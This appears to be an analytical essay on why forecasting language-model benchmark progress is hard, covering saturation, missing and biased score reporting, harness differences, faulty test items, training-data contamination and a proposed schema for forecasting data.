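Forecasters of language benchmarks usually have only a handful of past results because most benchmarks stay useful for only a short time. Systems passed the human score on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, within about a year of each benchmark's release. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, systems took more than 15 years to do so on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls.

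Models reached the human score on SuperGLUE even faster. The company Contextual AI showed this in 2023 with a chart that sets the score of the best system in each benchmark's original paper to −1 and the human score to 0. Researchers had responded by making much harder tests, and had begun giving models a few worked examples, or none, instead of training them on each task. Progress on the chart then looked slightly slower. But by 2023 models had basically solved HellaSwag, and only BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection of BIG-bench tasks, still left much room for progress. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, followed in 2024.

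A forecaster can't simply join these records into one long series, because the tasks and the way researchers tested models both changed. The zero on Contextual AI's chart marks the human score, which isn't a consistent baseline because it may come from crowd workers on one benchmark and from experts on another.

### Saturated and abandoned benchmarks

Most benchmarks have even shorter records than these famous ones. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only half of the 1,318 language benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

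They also sorted 1,079 record curves by shape, each with at least five entries over at least a year. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed nearly flat before a sudden rise. These shapes are clear only in hindsight. A curve that has levelled off may have reached its ceiling, or it may be about to jump, as the MATH record did in June 2022. It may also be flat because researchers have lost interest. Many benchmarks had no new records from 2019 on, and the records alone don't show whether anyone had tried to beat them.

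Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, most of them in regular use by developers. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = e^(−R²).

An index near 1 means the test can't separate the top five models. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

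The count of 29 depends heavily on an unusual choice. To keep a few enormous test sets from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88% on 500 questions, and the test counts as having about 22, the error of the gap is 9 points and the index is high, at 0.82. With all 500 questions, the error is 1.9 points and the index is low, at 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues used the real number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, though their order hardly changed. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting saturated ones. The formula also partly explains their finding that larger tests are less saturated, because a larger n makes the error smaller.

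### Linking old tests to new ones

The simplest way to lengthen a benchmark's record is to run old models on new tests. If someone ran GPT-3 and its successors on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark's scores would go back to 2020 instead of 2024. This has to be done before companies withdraw their old commercial models. Running new models on old tests also helps, until they all score near the top.

Benchmark makers can also link tests through shared questions. Suppose a new, harder test includes 100 questions from an old one. Last year's best model scored 70% on the whole old test and 50% on those 100 questions. This year's best model has taken only the new test, and it scores 70% on the shared questions. The rise from 50% to 70% is a gain of 0.85 on the logit scale. Adding the same gain to the older model's 70% on the whole old test suggests that the new model would have scored about 84% on it.

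With 100 shared questions, sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95% range of about 75% to 91%. With 1,000, the range shrinks to about 82% to 87%. The calculation also assumes that the shared questions are typical of the old test and that neither model saw them in training, so the test makers should keep them private. The organisers of the WMT translation contest could reuse a hidden part of each year's test set to make results comparable across years. The Epoch Capabilities Index links tests through models that have taken both, so it depends on developers happening to run the same tests.

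### Scores that nobody published

Developers choose which scores to publish when they release a model, and they have an obvious reason to prefer good ones. Many other scores are missing from public sources. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that the BenchPress table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks before filtering, with public scores for only 7.6% of the combinations. Popular models and popular benchmarks had far more scores than the rest.

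If developers withhold low scores more often than high ones, predictions for the missing scores will tend to be too high. The usual back-test can't detect this bias, because it hides some published scores and predicts those. State-of-the-art scores are probably less affected, since developers like to announce records. But developers can stop reporting a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and then the record may stop rising even though models continue to improve.

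Leaderboards introduce another bias by keeping mainly the best results. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 80% on some type of question. On a test of 500 such questions, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of the five scores will average about 82%. With fifty such models, the best score will average about 84%, so the record rises by 2 points although no model is any better. The real effect is smaller because models tend to fail on the same questions, but a forecaster would need all fifty scores to measure it.

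Barnett's extrapolation, Erdil and Sevilla's test on machine-learning benchmarks and Ott and colleagues' study all used data from Papers with Code. To estimate how much Papers with Code missed, Ott and colleagues took a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited any of 20 benchmarks. Fourteen reported new records, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers with Code had results from 95, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on only fourteen papers, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

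Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025. The data are still public, according to Coursera, an online education company. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the leaderboards are gone and that the old address leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Codesota presents itself as the successor, so it has an interest in how the closure is described. A Hugging Face engineer who posts as nielz_r has been rebuilding the leaderboards with AI agents that read papers, but when he posted about the work, he had included only prominent papers that he knew had set records. A forecaster who used those results would face the same bias as before.

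*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public collection of benchmark results in 2026. By May it had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. If two sources report different scores for the same model and benchmark, the collection keeps both, along with what each source recorded about the test. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the collection, also offers a tool for interpreting the results, described in *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. Coverage is still uneven, as five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models. Epoch AI maintains a smaller collection and runs many tests itself. Its *AI in math* lists new comparisons from September 2026.

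### The cost of a complete table

A complete table of models and benchmarks would remove the bias from missing scores, but it would be expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test 9 models on 9 benchmarks for AI agents, or roughly $490 per combination. BenchPress's filtered table has 8,568 empty cells, and filling them all once at that price would cost about $4.2 million. Many of the missing tests are simple question sets that cost much less, but one run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model.

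Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They call the estimate conservative because it excludes agents, repeated runs and human marking, among other things.

A random sample would be much cheaper than a complete table. A forecaster could pick 200 empty cells at random, run those tests and compare the results with the predictions. At $490 each, the tests would cost about $100,000. If individual predictions are typically off by 10 points, the sample would show their average bias to within about 1.4 points. It would also show whether predictions are worse for scores that developers chose not to publish.

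### The same name for different tests

Two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Batzner and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, for which different sources reported MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% because they used different evaluation harnesses. This gap of about 15 points is more than half as large as the rise in the MMLU record between the summer of 2021 and June 2022.

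Perplexity has a similar problem. One program adds up a model's loss over a text and divides by the number of tokens, while another divides the same total by the number of words. A word often consists of several tokens, so the second method gives a higher perplexity. On WikiText, Batzner and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
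| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama's perplexity is half of OPT's by the first measure but only 28% lower by the second. Llama splits the text into more tokens per word, which makes its average loss per token smaller. Mixing the two measures in one trend could create a false jump or hide a real one.

Even a careful rerun may not reproduce an official result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a collection of language benchmarks maintained at Stanford University. They compared the answers question by question and found causes of disagreement that they could not have told apart from the final scores alone. On one test, the same instructions had selected different examples. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On a third, a test of factual knowledge,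 about 92% of the marks agreed, as one would expect from random variation in the models' answers.

### Faulty questions

Mistakes in a benchmark can lower the maximum score that a forecaster should assume is achievable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, correct solutions failed because the automatic tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name.

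A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The AI Digest's readers had forecast 88% for the end of 2025, so their error came partly from faults in the benchmark that they could not have known about.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are faulty. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed some of the faulty ones. One reason is that some tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, so faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

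FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350.

The AI Digest's forecast for FrontierMath, which looked almost perfect, was for the uncorrected version. If every faulty problem in that version's three main tiers had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 57%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the corrected version shows a significant increase in mathematical ability. Models stayed in broadly the same order, according to a summary by the news site backlist. Epoch AI also published new scores for some older models, which is the right way to connect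 two versions of a test.

Language benchmarks have similar faults. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaked test items, in 40 of their 60 text benchmarks. Some faults make a test too easy. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes models that often answered correctly from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the items had such regular habits. A forecast for SNLI therefore partly predicted how well systems would learn those habits.

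### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test items or their answers. It can by itself make scores rise over time, because the longer a test has been public, the more often its items appear in the text that developers collect.

OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had seen material from SWE-bench Verified in training when the model solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One problem required an option called "edit_only", which its description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added the option around that version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of the description for some problems.

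GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, though OpenAI used another model to check for this. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but it does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

Keeping test items private should help, but the evidence is limited. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that keeping items private does not prevent saturation. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large effect. Saturation also differs from contamination, since a model can score near the maximum on a private test without having trained on its items.

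A better check is to compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data end. If it does much better on the older ones, leaked answers are a likely cause, although the newer questions may be harder. The comparison requires a date for every question.

### Compute, spending and the age of the questions

Forecasts based on compute require data on how much compute each model used, which developers rarely disclose. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, even the number of parameters is available for only 3% of results, averaged over 31 reporting formats. Settings that affect a model's answers are also usually missing. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum answer length are each reported for 23%.

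Forecasters can estimate compute from a model's size, hardware and training time, but errors in these estimates make the fitted line of benchmark score against compute too flat. If models' true compute typically varies by a factor of ten and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the slope will be about a fifth too small. When a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the fitted line will show about 8, and a forecast for a model with 100 times the average compute will be about 4 points too low. Publishing a range for each estimate would let forecasters correct for this.

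Forecasters also need scores at several levels of spending on the test run, with the harness held fixed. Hugging Face cites an experiment in which the cost of running agents on identical tasks varied by a factor of 33, depending on the setup. Higher spending does not always improve the score. On CocoaBench, a test of digital assistants, Batzner and colleagues found that two harnesses with GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy at different costs. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching to a cheaper harness raised accuracy with one version of Claude Opus and lowered it with another.

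Data on the age of the questions is also missing. When Thomas and colleagues tested unchanging models, the error in predicting the next year's performance grew steadily with the age of the evaluation. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score was more than twice as large when the evaluation was 12 months old as when it was one month old. Whether scores rose or fell on newer questions depended on the task. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer questions about scientific citations but better on newer questions about the news.

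This finding matters for benchmarks that replace their questions every year, because a change in the record then reflects both better models and different questions. Running one unchanged model every year separates the two effects. If that model loses 3 points on the new questions while the record rises by 5, the best models have improved by about 8 points. The finding can't be used to predict how much better next year's models will be, and it isn't a reason to discard old results when fitting a trend in the state of the art.

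### One usable entry

An entry in a database for forecasting should contain at least the following.

| Field | What to record | What it allows a forecaster to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, developer, and the service or software that ran it | Tell apart systems that share a name |
| Dates | Model release, end of training data, test run, publication of the score, and writing of each question | Use only what people knew at the time, and check for leaked answers |
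| Training compute | Number of operations, parameters and training tokens, with a range for any estimate | Relate scores to compute without flattening the trend |
| Benchmark | Version, exact set of questions and known faults | Set the floor and ceiling, and connect versions |
| Harness | Prompts, worked examples, tools, scoring code and limits on length | Separate better models from better test setups |
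| Spending | Tokens, time and money for each question | Compare models at the same budget |
| Item-level answers | The full answer and mark for every question, under a permanent label | Rescore old models, link tests and compare models precisely |
| Repeated runs | Every complete run, including poor ones | Estimate noise |
| Human scores | Results on the same questions, with the people's expertise, time and tools | Give the score a meaning outside the benchmark |
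| Source | Who ran the test, and whether they promised to publish before seeing the score | Estimate reporting bias |

The item-level answers would add the most value for the least effort, because whoever runs a test already has them. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 questions. From the totals alone, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.75 points, so it could easily be luck. The item-level answers might show that the models differed on only 60 questions, with the second right on 40 and the first on 20. The standard error is then under 0.8 points, and the improvement is probably real. If someone later finds a wrong answer in the key, they can also correct every old score without rerunning any models.

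Publishing the questions would leak them to future models. Test makers can instead publish the scores under permanent labels and share the questions and answers only with researchers who agree to keep them private.

Repeated runs are worth paying for when scores change slowly. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* cites evidence that random variation in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs. If the typical variation is 2 points, averaging five runs reduces it to about 0.9, but it doesn't reduce the error from having too few questions.

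Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete entries, which lets them include thousands of old results. This suits an archive, but a forecaster would do better with a much smaller set of complete entries, such as 30 models from several years, all tested on the same 40 benchmarks. Researchers could start with models with published weights, since no company can withdraw those.

### A back-test for language and games

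With such data, researchers could compare forecasts for language tasks with forecasts for games and control, provided they measured the same thing in both areas. Dorner's doubling times, taken from published training curves, describe how quickly systems learn, so they can't be compared with errors in forecasts of MMLU scores. A fair test would use the best score at a given date, with a fixed budget, for both.

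The benchmarks should come from a list as it stood at a past date, such as every benchmark with at least eight dated results by January 2023, so that it includes those researchers later abandoned. Each language benchmark should be paired with a game or control task that has a similar number of results, a similar age and a similar distance from its ceiling. Otherwise, games might seem more predictable only because their records are longer.

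For each benchmark, the researchers would pick several past dates and forecast the record 6, 12 and 24 months after each, using only scores public by that date. They should choose the curves, ceilings and baselines before looking at any outcome. Thomas and colleagues required at least five years of yearly results or twelve months of monthly ones before making a forecast. Few language benchmarks stay useful for five years, so monthly results would be more practical.

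Someone would also have to run the leading models of each period on every benchmark, including the abandoned ones. Without those runs, the best recorded score on a benchmark that nobody had attempted for two years would stay flat, and a forecast of no change would look perfect.

Errors in points aren't comparable across benchmarks with different scales, so the researchers should divide each benchmark's average error by the average change in its record. A 5-point miss on a language test whose record rose by 20 points then counts the same as a 50-point miss on an Atari score that rose by 200. They should also report how often the outcomes fell within the forecasters' 80% ranges.

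With more pairs, the test could detect smaller differences. If the ratio of language error to game error typically varies by a factor of 2.7 from pair to pair, the smallest detectable difference would be about a factor of 2 with ten pairs and about 1.4 with forty.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the pairs are independent, and one new language model can raise dozens of records in the same week. Forty benchmarks followed through a single generation of models could amount to little more than one observation, so the back-test would have to cover several generations.
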